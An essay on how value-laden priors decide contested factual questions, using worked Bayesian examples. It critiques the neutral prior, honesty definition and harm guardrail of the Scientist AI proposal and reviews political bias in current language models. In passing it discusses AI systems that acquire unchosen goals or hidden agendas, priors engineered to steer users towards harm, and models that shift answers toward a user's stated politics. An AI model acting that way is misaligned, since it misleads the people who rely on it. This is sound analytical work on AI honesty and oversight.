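# Value-laden priors in AI world models on contested empirical questions

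## What a prior is and when it decides the answer

Bayesian inference uses evidence to revise probabilities that a person or a machine already holds. The starting probabilities are the prior, and the revised ones are the posterior. AI systems that make predictions also need a starting point of this kind. Researchers use the term "world model" for the part of an AI system that represents how the world is likely to be and behave, and some want to train systems whose answers approximate the posterior given by an openly stated prior and dataset.

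Where data are plentiful, the choice of prior soon stops mattering. Contested empirical questions are questions of fact on which informed people disagree along political, moral or scholarly lines, such as whether sanctions shorten wars, or why one country's workers joined unions and its neighbour's did not. But the data on them are often so thin that the prior largely determines the answer, and the choice of prior may rest partly on what someone cares about or which mistakes they most want to avoid. A prior chosen on such grounds is value-laden. When an AI system answers millions of people from one prior, that choice affects far more people than one scholar's prejudice does.

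### Bayes' rule

As Trotta (2008) sets it out in *Bayes in the sky*, a review written for cosmologists, Bayes' rule makes the posterior probability of a hypothesis proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. With two rival hypotheses it is easier to work in odds. Write the rule once for each hypothesis, divide one line by the other, and the overall probability of the data cancels, which leaves

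posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose that four towns try a policy and it succeeds in three of them. Optimists think the policy succeeds three times in four, and pessimists think it succeeds one time in four. The chance of three successes and one failure, in a particular order, is 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 0.105, if the optimists are right, and 0.25³ × 0.75, or about 0.012, if the pessimists are right. The result is therefore 9 times as likely if the optimists are right. Someone who began at even odds now gives the optimists odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 per cent. Someone who began at 1 to 20 ends at 9 to 20, or 31 per cent. Both people have read the evidence correctly, and both have multiplied their odds by 9.

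A success rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and statisticians often describe a prior over that range with a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) works like a record of *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures, so after *s* successes in *n* new trials the estimated success rate is (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*). Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning it treats every success rate as equally probable. Beta(2, 8) is sceptical, equivalent to having already seen about ten towns, two of which did well.

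| Prior | Estimate before any data | After 3 successes in 4 | After 300 successes in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Sceptical, Beta(2,8) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

The gap closes because the sceptic's prior always counts as ten imaginary towns, while the number of real towns grows. The imaginary towns make up 71 per cent of the total when there are four real towns and about 2 per cent when there are four hundred. With four real towns, the two priors also give opposite answers on whether the policy succeeds more often than not, which is what a council would want to know. The flat prior gives a probability of 81 per cent and the sceptical prior gives 13 per cent.

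In Trotta's general example, two scientists with different bell-shaped priors measure the same quantity with the same instrument, and after 100 data points their posteriors are practically indistinguishable. Philosophers have proved theorems to similar effect, and some use them to defend the view that people may start from whatever prior they honestly hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes these "merging-of-opinions" results: under certain conditions, two people must be certain that their probabilities will converge as shared evidence accumulates without end. The theorems concern what people must expect, and they don't guarantee agreement after any given amount of evidence.

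### When the gap stays open

The most obvious reason a prior decides the answer is a lack of data, but how much data is enough depends on the size of the effect. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) reanalysed a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls among the children of the most attractive parents was 8 percentage points higher than among the rest, with a standard error of 3.3. Under a flat prior, there is a 99.2 per cent chance that attractive parents have more daughters. But the share of girls among births is stable at about 48.5 per cent, and known differences between groups are around half a point or less. With a prior based on that knowledge, the estimate fell from 8 points to 0.007 of a point. A looser prior, which allowed for differences of up to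 a point, gave 0.2. A sample of 3,000 provides almost no information about an effect this small, though it would be adequate for a true difference of 5 points.

If a person gives a hypothesis a prior of exactly zero, no evidence can change their mind, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. The convergence theorems therefore require that the two people not assign probability zero to different events, as *Essays on Learning and Induction* states. In an AI system, this problem is more likely to arise by omission, because a hypothesis that nobody put on the list has, in effect, a prior of zero.

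When two hypotheses imply the same data, their likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds however much of that data comes in. If one historian blames a revolution on bread prices and another blames it on a split in the army, and both accounts imply the same riots in the same month, another thousand documents about the riots will not help decide between them. Gelman and colleagues give a mathematical case, a randomly varying curve over a fixed stretch of time. The two unknowns are how widely the curve varies overall and how far apart two points must be before they are nearly independent. Measuring the curve ever more densely within that stretch pins down one combination of the two unknowns but never each of them separately, so the prior continues to affect the answer no matter how many measurements are added.

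Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that two ideally rational people can end up further apart after learning the same finite body of evidence, and that an infinite stream of shared evidence does not rule this out. In everyday life, this can happen when people disagree about whether a source is honest, since a reader who thinks a newspaper usually lies has reason to become less confident in whatever it reports.

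Contested questions in politics and history often meet several of the conditions under which a prior decides the answer. A country that elects a president every four years produces only 25 results in a century, the earliest of them from an electorate very unlike today's. Historical events can't be rerun, and the people who recorded them often had a side, so fifty documents may provide no more independent evidence than two or three witnesses would. Questions that have been tested in hundreds of clean trials also tend to stop being contested, which leaves those with less data. Gelman and colleagues point out that where data become rich, researchers can and should move on to finer questions, for which the data are thin again.

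In comparative politics, researchers often cannot collect more cases. Western and Jackman (1994), in *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*, note that there are between 15 and 21 advanced capitalist democracies, depending on who counts, and that researchers already have data on all of them. Adding years helps little, because institutions barely change from one year to the next. They discuss a dispute over why some countries have far more union members than others. Michael Wallerstein attributed the difference to the size of the labour force, arguing that large ones are harder to organise, while John Stephens attributed it to industrial concentration. Across the 20 countries in the data, the two variables had a correlation of −0.92. Countries with large labour forces tended to have less concentrated industry, so the two theories predicted nearly the same pattern.

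Western and Jackman built one prior for Wallerstein and one for Stephens, then analysed the same data with each. The estimated labour-force effect was negative under both, so the prior did not matter much there. It mattered more for concentration. Under Wallerstein's prior the estimated effect was 4.9, with a 90 per cent range from −15.5 to 25.3, so it could be large in either direction. Under Stephens's prior it was 9.4, with a range from 1.4 to 17.3. Only someone who already believed that concentration helps unions could conclude from these 20 countries that it does.

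### Kinds of prior

Subjective priors express what a particular person believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strict subjective view permits any coherent prior. A prior is coherent, roughly, if it obeys the rules of probability and so does not commit the person to a set of bets that is bound to lose. The usual objection is that this permits almost any prior, including those under which no amount of experience ever supports a generalisation.

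Default priors are meant to spare people from having to choose a prior. The oldest comes from the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Later ones, such as those of the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, follow from a formula. People often call these priors "uninformative", but the word is misleading because different default priors can give different answers from the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If every length is equally probable, the chance that the side is under 2 centimetres is 1/3. If instead every area between 1 and 16 square centimetres is equally probable, the chance is 3/15, or 1/5. A prior that is flat over orders of magnitude, as a symmetry argument in the tradition of Jeffreys recommends, makes it 1/2.

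A flat prior assumes that one scale is the natural one, and this affects the answer for quantities that people argue about too. A flat prior over a country's annual growth, from 0 to 4 per cent, puts a 50 per cent probability on growth below 2 per cent. A flat prior over the size of the economy in thirty years, across the same range of outcomes, puts that probability at 36 per cent.

How much the choice of prior matters depends on the data, as an example from Gelman and colleagues shows. If 40 of 75 trials succeed, the flat prior and Jeffreys' prior for a success rate, Beta(½,½), both give an estimate of about 0.53. If all 75 succeed, the flat prior gives a 1.3 per cent chance that the next trial fails, and Jeffreys' prior gives 0.7 per cent. That twofold difference matters for a safety question, and it comes entirely from the choice between two default priors.

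D'Agostini, in *Overcoming priors anxiety*, complains that default priors give practitioners an "illusion of objectivity". In his example, someone measures a page twice and gets results 0.3 millimetres apart. With the conventional default prior, 99.9 per cent confidence requires an uncertainty of 9.5 centimetres, which anyone familiar with rulers would know is far too large. Robert (2018), in *On the relevance of the Bayesian approach to Statistics*, is more favourable to defaults. He grants that every prior adds some information, but still thinks reference priors, a family of formula-based defaults, are a useful shared fallback when prior information is missing, as long as nobody treats them as containing no information. That seems right, and it makes a default prior a convention, which people can accept or decline.

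Evidence-based priors draw on earlier data, as the sex-ratio prior drew on birth records. They are the best option where the earlier data are good and the cases are alike. On contested questions, building them still takes a good deal of judgement. To build Wallerstein's prior, Western and Jackman compared Sweden with Norway in 1950. Sweden's labour force was about twice as large, and the gap in union membership was about 20 percentage points. They attributed a fifth of that gap to size, a fraction they call rather arbitrary. A different pair of countries or a different fraction would have given a different prior, equally well supported by evidence.

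### How values get in

None of this yet makes a prior value-laden. Data alone never settle a conclusion, but that does not mean values must fill the gap. In *Values in Machine Learning*, a December 2025 draft, Sterkenburg discusses a 2024 argument of this sort that Johnson made about learning algorithms. He finds parts of it too quick, since designers also have reasons that concern only getting at the truth, but he accepts that putting those reasons into practice brings in other value judgements. He also borrows a distinction between values as causes of a choice and values as reasons for it. Values are trivially among the causes of nearly every choice, if only because somebody cared enough to start the project. The more interesting claim is that a value was someone's reason for a choice, either because it motivated them or because it serves to justify the choice. Values can enter a prior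 as reasons in at least three ways.

Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the problem of how much evidence to require given how bad an error would be. Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, give the example that one should want stronger evidence that a batch of parachutes will open than that shoppers will like a new shampoo bottle. The classic Bayesian reply is that the scientist only reports probabilities, and whoever must act then weighs the consequences. In the example of the four towns, if adopting a policy that fails is four times as bad as passing up one that works, the council should adopt the policy only when the probability that it works is above 80 per cent. The flat prior gave 81 per cent, so the council narrowly decides to adopt it. An analyst who disliked waste and chose the sceptical prior for that reason, without saying so, would have reported 13 per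 cent. The council would then apply its 80 per cent threshold, which already reflects how bad failure would be, so the concern about waste would be counted twice.

How far this separation can hold is disputed. Steel, whose argument Parker and Winsberg report, objects that real scientists seldom have precise degrees of belief. They have to choose how to represent their uncertainty, often by picking a convenient distribution, and that choice raises the same worry about costs as any other. *Inductive risk* (2022) defends the Bayesian view that an idealised reasoner need not make such value judgements, but adds that in some cases even this reasoner should. Babic, a philosopher, ties the choice of priors, including the principle of indifference, to attitudes towards the risk of being wrong. For an AI system, keeping costs out of the prior is a reasonable aim, but somebody has to check that it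 has happened.

Values can also enter a prior through the choice of vocabulary and comparison cases. Splitting the probability evenly gives 50 per cent if the question is whether a government was to blame for a famine, yes or no, but only 25 per cent to the government if the possible culprits are listed as the government, drought, a blockade and the rebels. Whoever draws up the list may have no view about the answer, only about which distinctions are worth making. The choice of past cases from which to take a base rate works the same way. Parker and Winsberg describe a similar effect in scientific modelling. Modellers build their simulations to be accurate about the quantities that matter to them or their sponsors, and tolerate distortion elsewhere, so different priorities would have produced different probabilities even with the same background knowledge. This is not wishful thinking, they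 argue, since caring about rainfall more than wind does not make anyone hope for a particular forecast. The effect is also hard to undo, because after years of layered adjustments often nobody can say what an older priority still contributes.

The remaining route to a prior is wanting a particular result. This is plainly illegitimate, but the mathematics does not rule it out, because a wishful prior can be coherent. D'Agostini's safeguard is that a probability should be one at which its holder would really bet, which is meant to keep belief separate from convenience or wish. He also suggests running Bayes' rule backwards to find the prior that would lead to somebody's existing conclusion. Suppose a critic looks at the four towns and still gives the optimists only a 5 per cent chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio was 9 in the optimists' favour, so the critic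 must have started at odds of 1 to 171. One can then ask whether the critic would have bet at those odds before any town had tried the policy.

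## The Scientist AI Predictor and its "epistemically neutral" prior

Scientist AI is a proposed design in which the developers would have to write the prior down. It comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build it. Developers train today's chatbots to continue human text and then to please human raters, and Bengio thinks both kinds of training can give a system goals that nobody chose. He wants a system that only estimates how probable statements are. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the prior as "intended to be broad and epistemically neutral". The paper states requirements and proves theorems about them, but reports no experiments.

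### How the design works

The system handles only statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." A statement like "Red is the best color" must first be rewritten as a fact about a speaker, for instance that Yoshua prefers red.

The prior, P₀, assigns probabilities to causal models. A causal model is a program that lists, for each statement, which other statements cause it, a rule for working out its truth from theirs, and some random noise. For example, part of a model might list high bread prices as a cause of a riot. P₀ must give every causal model in the class a probability above zero, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Longer models start with much lower probabilities than shorter ones.

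A process that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization produces the dataset, Dₙ, by sorting raw material into two kinds of record. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Nearly everything else is recorded as a communication act, meaning that a named source said something at a certain place and time. A line from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ therefore enters only as evidence that the Society made the claim, and the system must estimate whether the claim is true. The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but leaves the algorithm to later work.

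Conditioning P₀ on Dₙ gives the posterior, Pₙ. Each causal model gains or loses probability according to how well it explains the records. Pₙ can't be computed exactly because that would mean summing over an astronomical number of models, so the designers would train a neural network, the Predictor Q, to approximate it. Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, Q returns a probability for *y*. The training penalty is zero only if Q matches Pₙ on every question. More computing power can improve this approximation, but it doesn't make Pₙ itself more accurate.

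A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. Whenever a source claims something, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. This rule lets a user ask whether the sanctions worked and get more than an imitation of what people tend to write about them.

The last stage is a guardrail. Humans choose a harmful event, and the system uses Q to estimate its probability with and without the answer being released. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, the system withholds it. Raising the chance of a riot from 1 to 1.5 per cent adds about 0.41 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 0.4 would block the answer. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of harmful event a normative decision that humans should make, but the estimates of harm come from Q, and so ultimately from P₀. Two predictors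 with different priors may disagree about whether a forecast will start a riot, so that at the same threshold the system releases the forecast with one predictor and withholds it with the other.

### A prior that favours short theories

Bengio and colleagues' example of a neutral prior is based on description length. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the earlier paper on Scientist AI, explains that a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down, so each extra bit halves it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues count this as a safety advantage, since a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits to describe the agenda.

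The number of bits needed to state a theory depends on the language. Suppose two theories of a revolution explain the surviving documents equally well, but one relies on class conflict and the other on a particular pattern of grain storage. The class theory might be ten bits shorter in a language with a short word for class conflict and none for the storage pattern, and ten bits longer in a language that an agronomist designed. The designers' choice of language would then change the prior odds between the theories by a factor of about a million.

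Enough data will outweigh the choice of language. A program that translates between two general-purpose programming languages has a fixed length, so switching languages can add only a fixed number of bits to any theory. On contested questions, though, there may never be enough data. Each run of the four-town trial multiplied the odds by 9, so cancelling a ten-bit gap would take four such results, all pointing the same way. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language an important question and said it remains open whether the Bayesian approach is agnostic enough between theories.

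The 2026 paper allows statements in natural language, mathematics and computer code. It doesn't specify a coding scheme, so it leaves open how many bits an ordinary phrase would take. Schemes that give common phrases short codes would favour theories that already have a name, because an unnamed rival would need a longer description. The 2025 paper also proposes giving the system access to all existing scientific theories, so that it doesn't miss one that humans have already thought of. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives another small advantage to ideas that already have a literature.

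Even with the language settled, it isn't clear that short theories deserve higher probabilities. The economist Charles Manski, who works on policy decisions under uncertainty, writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) that he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, however one defines simplicity. He points out that simple parts often combine into complicated wholes, as individuals combine into families, firms and nations, and that understanding the parts isn't enough to understand the whole.

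Preferring simple hypotheses can still be a good policy for a learner. Manski notes that Sterkenburg's defence of this preference, from statistical learning theory, does not assume that the true hypothesis is simple. But P₀ feeds into the probabilities the system reports, so it also has to be a reasonable estimate of which theories are true. A theory in which five conspirators planned a riot takes more bits to describe than one in which the crowd got angry, so it gets a lower prior, even though some riots did have conspirators.

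In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes the posterior as what follows "assuming somebody gives us a fairly uninformed flat prior". But a description-length prior is not flat over theories, and a prior that is flat on one scale is uneven on another, as the example of the square's side and area showed. Who should supply the prior is a political question as well as a technical one, and a later section discusses it.

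### What "honest" means here

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest, which they define as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". By this definition, the prior, the model class and the data determine its outputs, and preferences about the consequences of its answers do not affect them.

Calibration normally means that of all the statements given a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent turn out true. A bad prior can ruin calibration. Bengio and colleagues accept that the honest posterior may be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data, or a class of models that leaves out the truth. Their definition of honesty therefore depends on how the predictor's outputs are determined. A predictor with an absurd prior counts as honest if it faithfully reports what that prior implies.

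This is close to how people use the word about each other, since someone who sincerely reports a mistaken opinion isn't lying. But it means two honest predictors can contradict each other when given the same records.

### Four meanings of "neutral"

A predictor might be called neutral because it has no goals, because its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, because it favours no answer, or because its answers don't rest on assumptions a reasonable person could dispute. Bengio and colleagues argue at length for the first two properties and prove a restricted version of the third. They do not argue that the answers are free of contestable assumptions, although this is what most people would want to know about a machine that answers political questions.

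The posterior has no goals. It is a rule that turns questions into probabilities, with no separate policy about what to report. Bengio and colleagues say it can contain models of malicious agents without being one, much as a historian can understand a tyrant. If the evidence pointed strongly to a hidden malicious agent, users could find this out by asking for explanations. The estimates of harm would also rise, so the guardrail would block more. In his talk, Bengio compares the ideal to the laws of physics, which have no preference for one state of the world over another.

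The trained network only approximates this posterior, and might in principle do so in a dangerous way. Bengio and colleagues argue that the harms in question would require a great many coordinated errors, and that nothing in training would steer the network toward them. In one illustration, a chatbot could cause severe mental-health harm to 100 users only if the guardrail failed on 100 critical turns with each of them. If 1 per cent of candidate predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues don't claim that the errors are independent, and use the number only to give a sense of scale.

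That estimate concerns departures from Pₙ, but a slant in the prior is already part of Pₙ. A perfectly trained Predictor would therefore reproduce the slant in every answer it affects, across millions of users, without incurring any training penalty.

Training uses a fixed dataset, and the rules forbid any signal that rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects of its deployment. If the Predictor forecasts that a bank will fail and the bank then fails, the outcome may enter the dataset for a later training run as an ordinary record, but nobody adjusts the current Predictor in response.

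Publishing a forecast can make it come true. A published prediction of a bank run can start one, and a published prediction of calm can prevent one, so either could turn out to be accurate. The software around the Predictor then chooses between them by explicit, audited criteria and may pick the safer one, so values openly decide the answer in such cases.

This part of the design would remove one source of slant, because a system that isn't rewarded for approval has no incentive to flatter the people who ask it about politics. But a prior can be slanted even without such rewards.

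Bengio and colleagues define a mathematical test for whether a predictor has a favoured answer. The test uses shuffles of possible futures that leave the past and every prior probability unchanged. A predictor passes, and is "consequence-invariant", if it always gives the same answer to a question and to its shuffled counterpart. Suppose a fair coin will decide next year which of two towns gets a hospital. Swapping heads and tails swaps the towns, so a predictor that passes has to give each town the same chance.

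The paper's Proposition 5.3 shows that the posterior always passes this test. The posterior probability of *y* given *x* is the prior probability of *x*, *y* and the data together, divided by the prior probability of *x* and the data together. A shuffle doesn't change the data, because they lie in the past, and by definition it doesn't change prior probabilities, so the shuffled question has the same posterior probability as the original.

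The proof works for any prior. If one prior gives a new housing policy a 90 per cent chance of success and another gives it 10 per cent, both posteriors pass the neutrality test. The test only permits shuffles that preserve prior probabilities, so it cannot exchange success for failure and does not detect either prior's slant. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the definition provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

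A footnote to one of their examples shows more clearly how the result depends on the prior. In the example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. Publishing any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent makes it true, so publishing 60 per cent makes the chance 60 per cent. If the prior is even over the forecasts that might be published, a predictor that passes the test cannot steer the number to +10 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −10. But if the prior is certain of one particular set of self-confirming forecasts, that set is also the posterior and passes the test, and one such set steers the number to +10. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition of invariance the posterior satisfies must be sensitive to the prior.

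An example from the 2025 paper shows that a preference and a prior can produce the same predictions. Bengio and colleagues call an agent goal-directed if it breaks a prior symmetry by preferring one outcome to another. They say that an ordinary classifier, trained to give accurate probabilities, has no goal, but that one which artificially puts twice as much weight on one class has a preference. With the usual logarithmic penalty, doubling the weight on a class doubles the odds that the best classifier gives it, so a case with even odds gets a probability of two-thirds. A Bayesian who starts with doubled prior odds for that class reports the same probabilities. Under the 2025 definition, the weighted classifier has a preference and the Bayesian only has a prior, but a user can't tell them apart from their answers alone.

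Bengio and colleagues (2026) say that the prior, P₀, is meant to be broad and neutral. One of the four ingredients of their safety case is that P₀ and the dataset should function as "purely epistemic inputs". They say that someone might engineer the prior or the collection of data so that the posterior steers its users towards harm, but they put this outside the paper's scope, along with harm from honest mistakes caused by lack of data. An appendix on the neutrality of the prior argues only that the posterior isn't a malicious agent, not that the prior is free of contestable assumptions.

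These are reasonable limits for a paper about rogue AI. Still, people who disagree about politics could dispute some of the design's assumptions. One is that the causal mechanisms that will operate in the future already operated in the past. That is safe for physics, but historians and economists argue about whether it holds for wages or revolutions. Another concerns which records count as facts. A national unemployment rate could be entered as a measurement or as a claim by a statistics office, and these offices are more independent in some countries than in others. By default, the paper treats doubtful records as claims, which is safer but makes the answer depend more on how far the system trusts each source.

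### Five sources and one claim

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the only evidence about history, psychology and society is usually communication acts, which often contradict each other. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this affects a posterior.

Let X be the claim that soldiers fired first at a demonstration, with a prior probability of 0.5, or even odds. Five newspapers report on it independently; three assert X and two deny it. Suppose each paper is right 60 per cent of the time, whether X is true or false. Each is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as likely to assert X if X is true as if it is false. Each assertion multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each denial divides them by 1.5, so the odds end at 1.5 to 1. If instead the three papers asserting X are right 55 per cent of the time and the two denying it 75 per cent, the assertions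 multiply the odds by about 1.83, the denials divide them by 9, and X becomes improbable.

| How often the newspapers are right | Likelihood ratio for X | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| All five 60% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Asserting papers 55%, denying papers 75% | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Asserting papers 75%, denying papers 55% | 18 | 0.95 |

Each row could come from a Predictor that fully satisfies the 2026 definition of honesty. None of these Predictors has a goal or has ever been rewarded for an outcome, and each one's posterior passes the shuffling test. Someone who trusts the opposition press would find the last row obvious, and someone who trusts the government press might find the middle row obvious.

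A more careful designer would avoid committing to any one row. If the system gives even odds to the last two rows, treating each group of papers as equally likely to be the better one, it gives X a probability of 0.63. That probability falls to 0.38 if the system starts out 80 per cent confident that the denying papers are better, and rises to 0.83 if it starts out 80 per cent confident in the asserting papers. The prior still determines whether the system judges X more likely true or false, although expressing the uncertainty this way is more honest in the everyday sense.

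### Can the data teach the system whom to trust?

The best reply available to Bengio and colleagues is that the designers would never set these percentages by hand. Communication acts come with their author, venue and date, which the system uses to learn how reliable each source is. Bengio and colleagues expect a factual claim's probability to depend on how well it explains many records at once, including paraphrases, contradictions and measurements.

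This reply is stronger than it may look, because the system can learn which newspapers are more reliable without a single confirmed fact, provided the papers are independent and tend to be right more often than wrong. Suppose the five newspapers have also disagreed about hundreds of other events, and nobody ever found out the truth about any of them. Two independent papers that are each right 75 per cent of the time will agree on 62.5 per cent of questions (0.75² + 0.25²), while two that are each right 55 per cent of the time will agree on 50.5 per cent. So if the denying papers agree with each other much more often than the asserting papers do, the system has good evidence that the denying papers are more reliable.

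The calculation assumes that the newspapers are independent, but on political questions they seldom are. Three newspapers with the same owner will agree whether or not they are accurate. In the extreme case, the newspapers within each group always agree, and the record shows only how often the two groups agree. If one group is right 55 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent, they agree on 52.5 per cent of questions, whichever group is the more accurate. Ten thousand more disputed events would not change the odds between the last two rows of the table, because the record is equally likely under both.

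The system could also check the papers' record on settled matters, such as prices or the dates of speeches. Suppose all five were right about these 95 per cent of the time. If that record carried over to X, then X would get a probability of 0.95, because when equally reliable sources split three to two, the majority's claim gets a probability equal to their reliability. But five such papers would split that way on only about one question in 44, so the disagreement suggests that a good record on prices doesn't carry over fully to the question of who fired first. The system has to assume how far it carries over, or learn this from other disputes with the same problem.

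Bengio and colleagues state a related assumption. With enough data, they expect facts about the world to explain much of what people say, because human beliefs are generally caused by states of the world. This is plausible for claims about the weather, but a speaker's nationality may predict their claims about who started a war better than the events do. In such cases, the truth of a claim explains little of what people say about it, and the claim's probability stays close to its prior. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone building the system should test premises of this kind. Those tests would be hardest in politics and history.

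They also address the objection that contextualization takes sides on whether contested claims have true answers at all. They reply that a record such as "this person said that torture is wrong" is true or false whatever one thinks about torture. The design's guarantee of accuracy covers determinate claims like that one, and they do not promise convergence on moral truth.

But this reply doesn't adequately address contested claims of fact. Whether soldiers fired first has a definite answer, and the design requires the system to assign it a probability. With enough computing power, the mathematics can guarantee only that the system will correctly judge statements about its own posterior, such as "Pₙ gives X a probability between 0.15 and 0.20". That statement is true for the middle row of the table and false for the last. A user who wanted to know about the soldiers would reliably learn what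 one prior implies about them, but not necessarily whether they fired first.

### Does reporting only probabilities keep values out?

Philosophers have debated inductive risk in science done by humans since the 1950s. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgements themselves, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means judging that the evidence is strong enough. Heather Douglas renewed the argument in 2000. Manski quotes Holman and Wilholt's 2022 claim that the debate over whether values have a legitimate role in science is largely over, but he doesn't say whether he agrees.

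This argument applies to a machine wherever a probability is turned into a decision. The guardrail does this when it releases or withholds an output. The 2026 paper also describes using the Predictor to sort statements into true, false and unknown with cut-offs, and every cut-off reflects some view of which error is worse. Bengio and colleagues accept this for the guardrail and leave its thresholds to people. They also assume that staying silent is the cautious option, and say that cases where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. One such case would be a question about whether the tap water is safe.

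Richard Jeffrey gave Rudner the Bayesian reply in 1956, arguing that scientists need only report probabilities. The same hypothesis may matter to people with different stakes, so no single standard of acceptance would suit them all. A prosecutor needs a much higher probability of X to charge the soldiers than an editor needs to send a reporter.

The Predictor comes closer to Jeffrey's ideal than any human scientist because it reports a probability. The design puts most of its caution into the guardrail's threshold, where the consequences of an error can't be counted twice. Jeffrey's answer shows that a machine can keep those consequences out of the step from prior to posterior. It doesn't explain how the designers arrived at the prior, which is the source of the difference between 0.17 and 0.95.

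Steel's objection about imprecise degrees of belief applies to the designers but not directly to the machine, which stores its probabilities to a fixed number of binary digits. Nobody has a considered opinion about how probable each of an unlimited number of causal models is, so the designers have to adopt a formula, and they may adopt it for reasons other than truth. The 2025 paper presents the simplicity prior's bias against theories with hidden agendas as an advantage. A designer who chose the formula for that reason would be letting how bad one kind of error would be influence the prior. That might well be a good decision, but it would be a value judgement, and it would also affect answers unrelated to rogue AI.

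Parker and Winsberg's point that modellers work hardest on the quantities they care about would apply to Scientist AI by design. The training penalty is a weighted average over questions, and Bengio and colleagues require that questions about safety get non-negligible weight. With unlimited computing power, the weights wouldn't matter, because the same posterior would be the best answer under any of them. With limited computing power, the Predictor will tend to be closer to the posterior on questions with more weight, and a dispute about land reform in a small country may get less.

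Users would get some warning of this. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could give a confidence interval around each probability to show how confident it is in its answer. But the margin for error in the 2026 paper measures the distance between the Predictor and its posterior. With enough computing power, that margin would shrink towards zero for all three rows of the newspaper table, while the probabilities would stay at 0.60, 0.17 and 0.95.

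## What today's language models assume on contested questions

Scientist AI is still a proposal. People now ask language models such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about sanctions, strikes and revolutions, and nobody has written down a prior for any of these models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its knowledge of the world is stored in billions of numerical weights, which no one can read as a list of hypotheses with probabilities. But when asked, it can give a probability that sanctions shortened a particular war. The probability it gives before the user supplies any evidence is its implicit prior on that question. That probability already reflects the training text, so it is a prior only relative to evidence introduced later in the conversation.

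### Where the starting assumptions come from

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict what people wrote. If most articles about a famine blame the government, then blaming the government becomes the likely way to continue a sentence about that famine, whether or not the articles are right. Bengio and colleagues want to record such articles as communication acts, which separates the fact that someone made a claim from whether the claim is true. Ordinary training on text doesn't separate the two, so a model can assign a claim a higher probability simply because many people repeat it.

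The mix of training text differs between languages, which may be one reason models' answers do too. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) scored popular models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches German voters to parties. The models' political alignment changed with the language of the questions, and larger models leaned further left.

Developers then adjust the model by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that fit a written standard. Since early 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has rewarded its models for answers that fit a list of character traits, according to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The traits mostly concern manner, but they could also affect the probabilities a model gives. A model that has learned to avoid partisan-sounding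 conclusions might give a claim a probability of 50 per cent when the training text alone would have led it to say 80. The user would have no way of knowing whether the evidence was balanced or the training had rewarded reticence.

The company that runs a chatbot writes a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. Anthropic reports that its system prompt can substantially change Claude's answers.

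The user's wording also affects a model's answers. Someone who writes "death tax" instead of "estate tax" hints at their politics, and a model trained to continue text may give an answer that reflects the same politics. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They replaced contested terms with rival ones and kept the substance of each question the same. The new wording reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 per cent for closed ones. Answers also moved towards the user's position when the user stated an ideology. The wording of a question may provide some useful information, but the asker's politics is poor evidence about whether a tax reduces investment.

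### Measuring an implicit prior

Some statisticians want to extract priors from language models because gathering existing knowledge and turning it into a prior takes a lot of work. According to *LLM-BI* (2025), a proposal for automating Bayesian analysis, earlier researchers found that priors supplied by a language model significantly improved on uninformative ones in clinical settings with few data. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler and Hellton (2025) asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to propose priors and then check their own proposals. The models got the direction of the associations right, but their moderately informative priors were often too confident and agreed poorly with the data.

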